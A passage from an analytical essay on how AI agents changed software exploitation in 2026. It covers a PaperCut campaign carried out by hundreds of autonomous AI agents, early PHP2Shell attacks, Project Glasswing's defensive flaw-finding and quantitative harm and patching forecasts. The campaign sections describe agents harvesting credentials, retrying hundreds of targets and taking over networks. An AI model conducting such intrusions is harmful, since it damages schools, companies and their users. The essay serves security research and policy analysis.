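| 15:54 | Work starts on comparing the two versions and developing exploits |
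| 16:09 | A scanning tool identifies 462 possibly vulnerable systems |
| 16:35 | The attacker builds a private test network |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, reaching 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 PaperCut systems compromised |
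| September 2, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours. Over the next 14 hours, the attacker refined the target list and prepared tools for use after each break-in, then began the main campaign. Even with AI, preparing to attack at scale took more than three times as long as getting the exploit to work once.

Hundreds of AI agents then carried out the attacks. They ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The attacker did not use OpenAI's models, so the safeguards in those models had no effect on the campaign.

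GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*). The security company Blackpoint Cyber found the attacker's files in a directory left open on the internet. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes on finished work, failures and next steps, kept so that a later session could continue where the last one had stopped.

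Many of the attacks failed. The attacker's records for September 1 show a run against 517 targets, and a summary from that day lists 291 failures by cause. The software could retry failed targets for up to 100 rounds, handling as many as 200 targets at a time. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI contributed most by reducing the human effort needed for research, debugging and repeated attempts, not by finding a new technique. A human team could do the same work, but few teams would spend days diagnosing 291 failed attacks on print servers.

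#### 395 organizations or 440 servers

GreyNoise identified 395 victim organizations in 48 countries. In their paper on patching queues, Cosandal and colleagues give the figure as 440 because they count instances (separate installations of PaperCut). GreyNoise linked 425 of those instances to the 395 organizations, some of which ran more than one, but could not link the other 15 to a named organization.

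GreyNoise's breakdowns by country and industry also add up to 440, although it labels the column "victims". SC Media's figure of 204 education organizations comes from the industry breakdown, so it probably counts instances and slightly overstates the number of schools and universities.

#### What the attacker did with the access

Most victims did not lose control of their whole network. The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 instances but gained full administrative control at only 12 organizations. Gaining that control took them between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at a US high school.

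In some cases, days passed between the break-in and the takeover because the attacker had not tried to go further. This is fairly direct evidence that exploits were not what limited this attacker, who had hundreds of break-ins to follow up and took full control in few of them. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access, steal data or demand ransoms. If the plan was to sell access, the attacker may not have needed full control.

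#### How much of this was due to AI?

AI agents clearly carried out the campaign, but it is uncertain how many of the victims would have escaped without them. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that by August 31, the day the attacker started, the widely used security toolkit Metasploit had a public module for testing whether PaperCut systems were exploitable. CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalog the same day. A competent attacker without AI might therefore have had a working exploit within a day or so.

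Several groups, including ransomware gangs, had also exploited an earlier PaperCut flaw widely in 2023. GreyNoise had seen the same server attacking products from Palo Alto, SonicWall and other companies since early July, so the attacker was already experienced. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that AI turns unskilled people into successful attackers, but better evidence that it lets an experienced attacker handle hundreds of victims with very little staff. In the earlier harm formula, that ability raises the attack rate much more than it raises exposure.

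Patching delays explain only part of the damage. The first two emergency patches were incomplete, and Rapid7 warned that anyone who had installed either one still needed the third, which came out on September 1. By then the main campaign had started or was about to. Some victims may have patched promptly and still been vulnerable. A patch adoption curve based on installations of the first patch would have shown their machines as safe.

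At some organizations, the agents gained full control by using two Windows flaws from 2021 that the owners had never patched. But in at least one case, a Cloudflare web firewall blocked the attack.

### PHP: attempts before the patch

The identifiers of the two PHP flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, leaked on October 20, a day before the patch. The first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the patch. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that the company's network of decoys had recorded it.

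The attempt also came three days before the identifiers began to circulate, so that leak cannot explain it. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone with access to the confidential report may have passed it on, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, with or without AI. The request came through a commercial anonymization service. More attempts followed in the hours before the patch, and they varied enough that Amazon suspects more than one attacker.

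These attempts hit decoys, and Riley reports that nobody knows whether they would have worked on a real server. If they would have worked, the early start exposed every vulnerable machine for up to four extra days, however quickly its owner patched. In the PaperCut campaign, by contrast, the agents developed their exploit from a patch that was already public.

Publication then increased the traffic. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late that evening. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to patch. According to Cross, the Dutch cyber security agency took its website offline as a precaution.

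The number of known victims grew much more slowly. On October 22, nobody had yet linked the traffic to a confirmed break-in. Defiant, which protects more than five million WordPress sites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts and found no compromised site. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls, targets in four countries, and a breach of a network linked to the US government. It attributed the attacks to hackers linked to China.

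The number of attempts is a poor guide to harm. Millions of attempts against PHP led to a few dozen publicly known victims in the first week, while the PaperCut attacker compromised 440 systems from a target list of a little over 500. Many attempts come from researchers and scanners that test every address they can find. The true number of PHP victims is presumably higher, because break-ins take time to discover and victims don't always report them.

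More victims may also appear later. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Owners who have ignored several years of updates are unlikely to install this one quickly.

Amazon argues that owners of internet-facing systems should measure patching time for critical flaws in hours, because deadlines of seven or 30 days assume that attackers act more slowly than they now do. The traffic after the announcement supports this for software as widely used as PHP. But even an instant patch would not have protected anyone between October 17 and October 21, so Amazon also advises owners to search their records for intrusions from October 17 onward.

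AI's role in these attacks is much less certain than in the PaperCut campaign. An AI-assisted audit run for defenders established that the flaws were exploitable, but nobody has shown that the first attackers used AI. If they learned of the flaws through a leak from the disclosure process, the audit indirectly gave them the opportunity to attack.

### The wider record

Two campaigns can't show whether attacks became more common overall. The most direct official statement comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

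The timing of the rise is more consistent with AI as a cause than most of the evidence on time to exploit is. The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and the PaperCut attack came at its start. But investigators have probably also become better at recognizing AI agents, which would increase the number of cases they identify even if attackers hadn't changed their behavior. The agency described familiar attacks that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which again suggests that attackers are using AI for labor.

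The agency also said that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is encouraging for organizations that follow such practice, but organizations as a whole fully fix few KEV-listed flaws.

Japan's figures show a steeper increase. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

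Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes every kind of unauthorized access. A single break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could produce hundreds of reports if each client has to file its own. The number of reports is strong evidence that something changed in October, but attributing the change to AI would require knowing how the attackers got in and what tools they used.

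Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 20% a year earlier. The data are often cited as evidence of AI's effect, but they end in October 2025, months before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 appeared. The best exploit-writing models therefore can't have caused the increase, though weaker ones may have helped some attackers.

A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Suppose exploits account for 20 of 100 breaches in one year. If the number of other breaches stays at 80 the next year, a 31% share means 36 breaches through exploits, an increase of 80%. But if breaches through stolen passwords and other routes fall from 80 to 45, the share rises to 31% even though there are still only 20 breaches through exploits.

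Amazon has described AI-assisted attacks from both before and after the release of the strongest models. Early in the year, it reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon presents the case as an example of AI enabling unsophisticated attackers to operate at scale. The case supports the expertise explanation better than the PaperCut campaign does, although the attacker may have lacked expertise in something other than exploit writing. It also shows that attackers could reach hundreds of victims with models much weaker than those available in the autumn.

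Between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's decoys captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing computer security. The requests contained the agents' working memory from real criminal campaigns. Google has also found an exposed server that was using AI to produce exploits. Such a server is good evidence that attackers use AI to write exploits, but the number of exploits on it is a poor guide to the number of victims.

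Much of this evidence became public because attackers were careless. The PaperCut attacker left a directory open, the ARTEX agents sent their memory to decoys, and Google's server was exposed. Attackers who protect their systems better may use AI just as much without anyone knowing. They may also be more selective and more skilled, so the known cases could make AI-assisted attacks look larger, noisier and easier to stop than they really are.

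### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

Defenders had access to the strongest model first. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to large companies and other organizations so they could find flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to study what happened next.

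Mosk's treated group has 13 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. A second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China that were not members at the launch. Anthropic expanded the program in June and didn't name the new members, so Mosk stops the second comparison in May. In both cases, the study compares how the Glasswing firms changed after the launch with how the other firms changed.

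| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
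| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a full comparison | No detectable change |

Glasswing firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, on top of an average of 29. The 120% and 40% estimates are far apart, but they cover different periods. The 40% estimate includes only the program's first two months, and Glasswing firms' disclosures were still rising in June. Large non-Chinese firms could also use strong public models that Chinese firms could not, so their AI tools were closer to those of the Glasswing firms.

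The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the additional flaws weren't old reports companies had been holding back. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, and the increase included many severe flaws. The better model therefore appears to have helped companies find serious flaws.

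#### Why the share fell and the number did not

Most of the fall of about two thirds in the share of flaws exploited within a month may reflect the larger number of disclosures rather than better defense. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed a total of about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.7%, within three months. With 36 more disclosures per firm, the total rises to 845. If attackers still exploit 6.5 of them, the share drops to 0.8% with no reduction in harm.

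The drop in the share of zero-days has a similar explanation. Companies often learn about a zero-day because somebody detects an attack. A model that scans code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, so adding its discoveries lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. If the program were preventing attacks, that number should also fall, but it stayed at about four a month. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed many of that period's zero-days before the launch. A preventive effect could therefore take longer to appear.

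Mosk calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established", partly because there are only 13 treated firms. The paper's abstract concludes more confidently that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. As far as the records show, defenders did fix the additional flaws first, but attackers might never have found most of them, so the benefit depends on how many they would have found.

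#### Evidence on the shortage of exploits

Mosk's data also bear on whether attackers were short of exploits. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number that attackers used did not change detectably. Mosk notes that we would expect this if attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. A standard system for predicting exploitation gave the new flaws about the same scores as earlier ones, so they didn't look less dangerous.

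However, attackers exploit so few flaws that Mosk can rule out a doubling of the number exploited but not a moderate change. An increase of two thirds, which would have matched the growth in exploit code, is not far below that limit. Relative to Chinese firms, exploit code also rose less than disclosures did. The results fit the view that attackers had enough exploits, but they don't exclude a substantial increase in attacks.

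#### What happened after the fix

Finding more flaws did not slow fixes for the flaws that companies disclosed. Mosk rules out a slowdown of more than about 13% for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for Glasswing flaws.

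But these figures leave out flaws that companies have found and not yet disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. The estimated increase in disclosures across all 13 firms is about 470 a month. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of organizations and kinds of flaws, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many flaws had not yet been checked or fixed.

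The study also does not measure when users install the patches. That timing matters because each disclosure gives users another patch to install and attackers another patch to study. If disclosures double and users can install only as many patches as before, machines will stay vulnerable for longer on average, even when vendors fix every flaw on time. Project Glasswing could therefore have made the newest versions of software safer while leaving slowly patched machines with more publicly known flaws.

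The attackers in the study also did not have Mythos Preview, the strongest model available for studying patches. Defenders had it, while attackers could use public models. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms, which found no change in the number of exploited flaws, covers flaws published up to May and follows them for at most three months. It therefore ends in late August, just before the PaperCut campaign and the rise that the UK agency reported. Attackers can still study the patches from those months to attack any machine that lacks them, and since August they have been able to use GLM-5.3 to do so.

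## Forecasting harm when attack and patching speeds both change

How much damage the new models cause next year depends on how quickly owners patch, how many flaws vendors disclose, and how many victims attackers can handle. All three are changing at once, so a forecast needs an estimate for each.

### A forecast in five steps

The harm formula becomes a forecast once somebody fills in its inputs for a particular product and period.

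1. Choose a class of products and its patch adoption curve, counted from the patch's release. Browsers and routers need separate forecasts.
2. Estimate when attackers will get the capability. In 2026, about four months separated the restricted Mythos Preview from the open-weight GLM-5.3, but that is a single case.
3. Estimate the share of flaws that attackers will exploit. VulnCheck's 1.4% for early 2026 and its 2023 peak of 2.7% are reasonable starting points.
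4. Set the attack rate and the loss per break-in.
5. State a range, and name in advance an observation that would count against it.

Suppose vendors disclose 100 flaws a year in one kind of business server, and each flaw affects 20,000 machines. Attackers can already use AI to exploit flaws faster when the year starts. All of these inputs are invented.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
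| Flaws that attackers exploit | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Open days per machine | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Break-ins per exposed machine per day | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Loss per break-in | $20,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Annual loss | $0.6 million | $15 million | $840 million |

The low and high totals are too far apart, because all four inputs are unlikely to come out low or high together. If the inputs are independent, a rough combined range comes from this formula:

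combined factor = exp(√((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …))

Each r is the ratio between an input's central value and its high (or low) value. The formula puts the high end of the range at about 10 times the central estimate and the low end at about a fifth of it, so the range narrows to between $3 million and $140 million.

The attack rate accounts for about half of the upward uncertainty and the open days for only 2%, so better patching data would do little to narrow this forecast. The attack rate is also the hardest input to measure, and it may not rise in proportion to model capabilities. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that money drives change in cybercrime more than technology does, and that criminals gain little from innovating while their old methods still pay. In the PaperCut campaign, however, at least one attacker found innovation worthwhile.

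To isolate AI's contribution, a forecaster has to run the calculation both with and without AI. Suppose that without AI, attackers would have exploited two flaws instead of three, machines would have been exposed to them for 47 days instead of 50, and the attack rate would have been 1 in 15,000. The loss would then be about $6 million, so AI adds about $9 million. Faster exploit writing accounts for the three extra days of exposure and raises harm by only 6%. The increases in the number of exploited flaws and in the attack rate each raise it by half.

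*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to falsify than a numerical one. But numerical predictions can also be hard to test. If attackers exploit two flaws a year on average, chance alone will produce three or more in about a third of years, so one year's count could hardly confirm a rise from two to three. The same rise would be easier to detect across ten similar product classes, where the pooled average would go from 20 to 30. Each flaw would also need the same follow-up time, as in VulnCheck's 31-day counts, to avoid the truncation that distorts time to exploit.

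### The backlog of old flaws

If attackers get a new capability halfway through the year, they can use it on flaws disclosed after that date and also go back to older patches and attack every machine that still lacks them.

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the size of this backlog:

open flaws = arrival rate × mean time open

If ten flaws arrive each month and each stays open for an average of 21 days, about seven are open at any time. If arrivals double, owners must halve that average to keep the number at about seven.

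Little's law requires the mean time that flaws stay open, including those that stay open for years. In Qualys's latest yearly data, the half-life was about 17 days, but the average machine stayed unpatched for about 68 days within the first year. With ten new flaws a month, using the half-life would give an estimate of six open flaws, while using the mean gives 23.

Little's law also assumes that owners patch flaws as fast as new ones arrive. Suppose the number of new flaws a company must patch each month rises from 10 to 14.5, matching the 45% rise in published vulnerabilities in early 2026, but its staff can install only 12 patches a month. The backlog then grows by 2.5 flaws a month, or 30 a year.

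Suppose a new capability lets attackers exploit a kind of flaw that was previously too difficult, and that vendors have long disclosed ten such flaws a month, each on 1,000 machines. The table compares the effect on the backlog for two products, counting each flaw on each machine as one instance.

| | Patched at 7% a day | Patched at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time open | 14 days | 100 days |
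| Instances already open when attackers get the capability | 4,600 | 33,000 |
| New instances each month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Old flaws' share of exposure in the first month | 41% | 86% |
| Old flaws' share of exposure in the sixth month | 0% | 19% |

An attacker who could immediately try every open instance would find about 43,000 in the first month for the slowly patched product, but only 10,000 in each later month. For the quickly patched product, the attacker would find 14,600 in the first month. Extrapolating from the first month would therefore overstate later attacks by a factor of about four for the slowly patched product and about 1.5 for the quickly patched one.

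The rise in attacks since September may include a one-time effect of this kind, because GLM-5.3 gave attackers a better tool for working through old patches. If so, autumn's growth rate is a poor guide to 2027. The continuing effect would still keep attacks above their earlier level, and attackers who keep automating could raise that level further.

### How much can patching speed up?

More frequent releases can remove some of the delay without any effort from users. A fix completed at a random time waits an average of 15 days for the next release under a 30-day schedule, but only 3.5 days under a weekly schedule like Mozilla's. If users then take four days to install the update, machines are exposed to an exploit written on the day of the fix for an average of 7.5 days instead of 19. The real gain is probably smaller, because fixes that need longer testing will miss the first release.

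Hotpatching saves a few more days, but mainly on managed Windows computers, which owners already patched faster than most other equipment.

Government deadlines cover some of the machines that are slower to be patched. From December 7, 2026, US civilian agencies must follow the patching schedule in CISA's directive BOD 26-04. They will have three days to patch flaws that meet all four of the directive's risk criteria. Less dangerous flaws get two weeks or two months, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. CISA also tells agencies to defer lower-risk work, which should free some staff for the urgent patches.

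If an exploit appears six hours after the patch and an agency installs the patch on day three, its machines are exposed for less than three days. That is far shorter than the 68-day average, but agencies would have to meet the deadline. The 2021 directive did not penalize agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

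The note also finds gaps in the guidance for flaws with no patch and for flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. PHP2Shell had no patch until four days after the first known attempt to exploit it. KEV listing is one of the four criteria for the three-day clock, so the clock can't apply while CISA is still confirming the attacks.

Cloud companies that serve the government face a clearer penalty, because they will lose their certification if they don't comply with new patching rules by the end of a grace period. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies their services, had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, it moved these dates to December 7, 2026 and March 7, 2027. Unless they have evidence otherwise, providers must also assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw. This default is sensible when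 AI agents can carry out steps that used to need a person.

AI could also speed up patching, but the benefit depends largely on which step it performs. Lohn and Jackson's model suggests that writing patches instantly would reduce exposure far less than installing them faster. An AI that found forgotten servers, tested updates against a company's own programs and arranged restarts would address more of the delay. The large patching datasets end in 2025, so they can't show whether companies have gained much from such tools.

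### More patches to install, and some bad ones

AI also gives system owners more patches to install. In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). According to Computer Weekly, he expects a "forced correction" in which vendors have to fix years of accumulated flaws because skilled people with AI can now exploit them at scale.

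SQ Magazine reports that the NCSC's advice included turning on automatic updates, even for embedded devices, and installing updates by default. But the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse thinks faster patching has limits. In Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026), he recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet and designing networks better as zero-days become easier to find. A machine that attackers can't reach from the internet is safer from both n-days and zero-days, however long its owner takes to patch.

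Updating by default has its own risk, because companies that install every update immediately would also install the faulty and malicious ones. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2017, a destructive worm called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through a hijacked update to an accounting program.

Suppose a company is deciding how long to test a patch for a flaw that attackers are exploiting on its 1,000 machines. At an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 per machine per day and a loss of $50,000 per break-in, each day of delay costs $5,000 on average. If one update in 200 is faulty, a faulty one costs $1 million, and a day of testing would catch it, then testing saves $5,000 on average. One day of testing therefore breaks even, while a week costs $35,000 and still saves only $5,000.

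For a flaw with only a 1.4% chance of exploitation, a week's delay costs about $500, and testing is clearly worthwhile. This supports the directive's approach of rushing a few patches and deferring the rest. But owners don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use, and faster exploit writing gives owners less time to find out.

### Organizations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI will do the most additional harm to "trailing-edge" organizations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

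Murphy and Stone start by asking why most organizations have escaped serious damage when so many are easy to attack. They think skilled attackers were scarce and chose targets that paid well. A company with weak security could reasonably expect to be left alone, so it spent little on defense. AI makes that expectation less safe because it does more of the attacker's work, lets less skilled people attack, and removes some of the habits that investigators use to identify culprits.

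Suppose an attempted attack on a small company has a 1% chance of earning $50,000, or $500 on average. The attempt isn't worth making if it takes $1,000 of an expert's time, but it is if AI agents can do it for $50, even though the company's security hasn't changed.

The breach of Equifax, the US credit reporting company, shows how much harm one unpatched system can cause. In March 2017, the company learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software for building web applications, and patched most of its systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it on May 13 and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down at the end of July. An internal audit years earlier had found that the company lacked a reliable inventory of its systems.

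Murphy and Stone suggest that less motivated attackers might never have noticed the missed server. AI agents that try every reachable target would be more likely to find it. But a faster exploit would have made little difference, because the application stayed unpatched for months.

This exposes a weakness in the second half of Murphy and Stone's argument, that AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner and leave slow organizations even further behind. As the exposure calculations showed, faster exploits increase exposure proportionally more for organizations that patch well. The claim that slow organizations will suffer greater harm depends on an increase in attacks, which Murphy and Stone also predict.

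Attackers may hold back to avoid provoking governments, but this restraint is arguably harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows. Attackers also can't always predict the damage they will cause. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said afterward that it had not meant to cause widespread disruption.

The attacks of 2026 only partly fit the argument. Nearly half of the compromised PaperCut installations belonged to education organizations, and an attacker would probably have ignored many of these if each break-in had needed a person's attention. But some PaperCut victims may have patched promptly, and PHP2Shell put every vulnerable server at risk before a patch existed. Slow patchers probably bear a growing share of the harm from n-days, but zero-days spread the harm more widely.

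### Could defenders gain in the long run?

A 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, summarized by Murphy and Stone, is more hopeful. Software that doesn't change contains a finite number of flaws. When attackers and defenders both search little, a flaw that an attacker finds is probably one that defenders missed. If both search much harder, defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, and most of those that attackers find have already been fixed.

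The argument works for software, but a fix protects a machine only after somebody installs it. If defenders have found and fixed a share d of the flaws, and a share S of machines lack any given patch, then:

chance that a flaw works on a given machine = 1 − d × (1 − S)

| Share of flaws fixed | 2% of machines unpatched | 30% of machines unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 65% |
| 95% | 7% | 34% |

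Finding nearly all the flaws makes the well-patched group about seven times safer, but the slowly patched group only about twice as safe. The slow group may gain even less, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Project Glasswing's extra discoveries therefore probably help most where updates are automatic.

New code adds new flaws, so the supply may never run out. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer covering them all. For n-days, defenders of browsers and phones could gain the long-run advantage while owners of hospital equipment fall further behind, and an overall average would hide both trends.

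### How published forecasts treat patching

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, treats deployment lag as important but doesn't quantify it. The report judges that AI will "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It also predicts a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. It says critical systems might become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, explicitly assuming that defenses lag or stay the same.

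The agency's prediction of more attacks has held up well, given the rise it has itself reported since September. It also predicted that the time from disclosure to exploitation would almost certainly keep shrinking, which is harder to confirm because of the problems with time-to-exploit statistics.

The NCSC's judgment that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 also looks too cautious. It expected skilled people to stay involved, but the PaperCut campaign, in which agents did most of the work, came close to full automation. The forecast may still be technically correct, since a person set up the campaign and its techniques may not count as advanced. The NCSC attaches a probability range to words such as "unlikely", but without a definition of "advanced" nobody can say for certain whether such an attack has happened.

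#### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went much further with numbers. The project, led by the AI safety organization SaferAI, modeled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

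An attacker has to complete every step to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. In one scenario, ransomware groups of about ten people attack small companies through known flaws. The model assumes that, without AI, ten such groups would each make 200 attempts a year. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine technical steps, such as getting in and moving through the network, gives a success rate of about 6%. That implies roughly 130 successful attacks a year, and victims would pay a ransom in about 30% of them.

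This scenario has no variable for deployment lag, even though the attackers depend on unpatched machines. An attempt counts only once the group has found a vulnerable system. Murray and colleagues argue that victims are plentiful, partly because about 10% of devices may still lack a patch after four months. If every small company began patching within a day, the forecast would not change until somebody revised the inputs.

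Faster exploit writing also has little effect in the model, because the scenario effectively assumes that the groups already have enough exploits. The model gives them a 100% chance of obtaining one without AI, and the researchers didn't ask for new estimates of steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. AI can still help the groups get into the network, but raising that step's success rate from 60% to 90% would increase successful attacks by only half.

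The researchers estimated AI's effect by asking experts how each input would change if a model could solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Where both methods were used, the human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

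With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. The decreases are probably not real effects. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to simulated experts that predicted AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to these experts' ranges being narrower than those in the original estimates.

A critic quoted in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the project, suspected that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than this chain of estimates. According to the reply, some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they were estimating, but the team was adding other evidence, such as simulated networks and incident records.

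Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, not a forecast, so it would be unfair to score them as one. But the PaperCut campaign offers a check on one important input, the number of attempts. The model's upper estimate without AI is 500 attempts a year for a ten-person group, and the PaperCut attacker ran attacks against 517 targets in one day. Most of those attempts were shallow. Even so, the campaign suggests that the number of attempts could be the largest source of change, which it wasn't in any of the nine scenarios.

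#### A forecast about worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study a rarer but more damaging attack. They ask what would happen if AI let more people write exploits that spread without user action, give attackers high privileges and work against widely used software. In a small survey with 17 to 21 respondents per round, security experts and successful forecasters considered a scenario in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could build such an exploit in three months.

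If that capability were widely available, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Halstead and Righetti's own risk model puts the added expected damage from the first major worm at about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the potential damage, so patching speed can affect the result only indirectly, mainly through the damage.

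Past losses are an imprecise guide to future damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, while Murphy and Stone estimate more than $4 billion. Small changes to the code, such as leaving out the kill switch, could also have made the attack far worse.

The survey also asked about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release, a policy that resembles what happened in 2026. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Their doubt seems justified for slowly patched products. If 1% of the remaining unpatched machines were patched each day, about 30% of all machines would still lack a patch after four months, even if the vendor had released it on the first day.

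The median expert predicted that AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster predicted 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because exploit writing improved so much with Mythos. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox don't settle whether open-weight models have reached this level, because a victim still had to load a web page.

#### When zero is not the cautious choice

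*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how much harm AI could add, assuming it gives defenders no help. The paper therefore calls its figure an upper bound, and acknowledges that most of the overestimate applies to less capable attackers. The assumption leaves much less safety margin in the estimate for the most capable attackers, who account for the largest estimated harm.

The bound also holds only if AI-assisted defense never increases harm. If AI produces more patches than owners can install, harm could exceed the bound. A forecast that includes defensive AI has to account for the extra patches as well as the flaws that AI removes.
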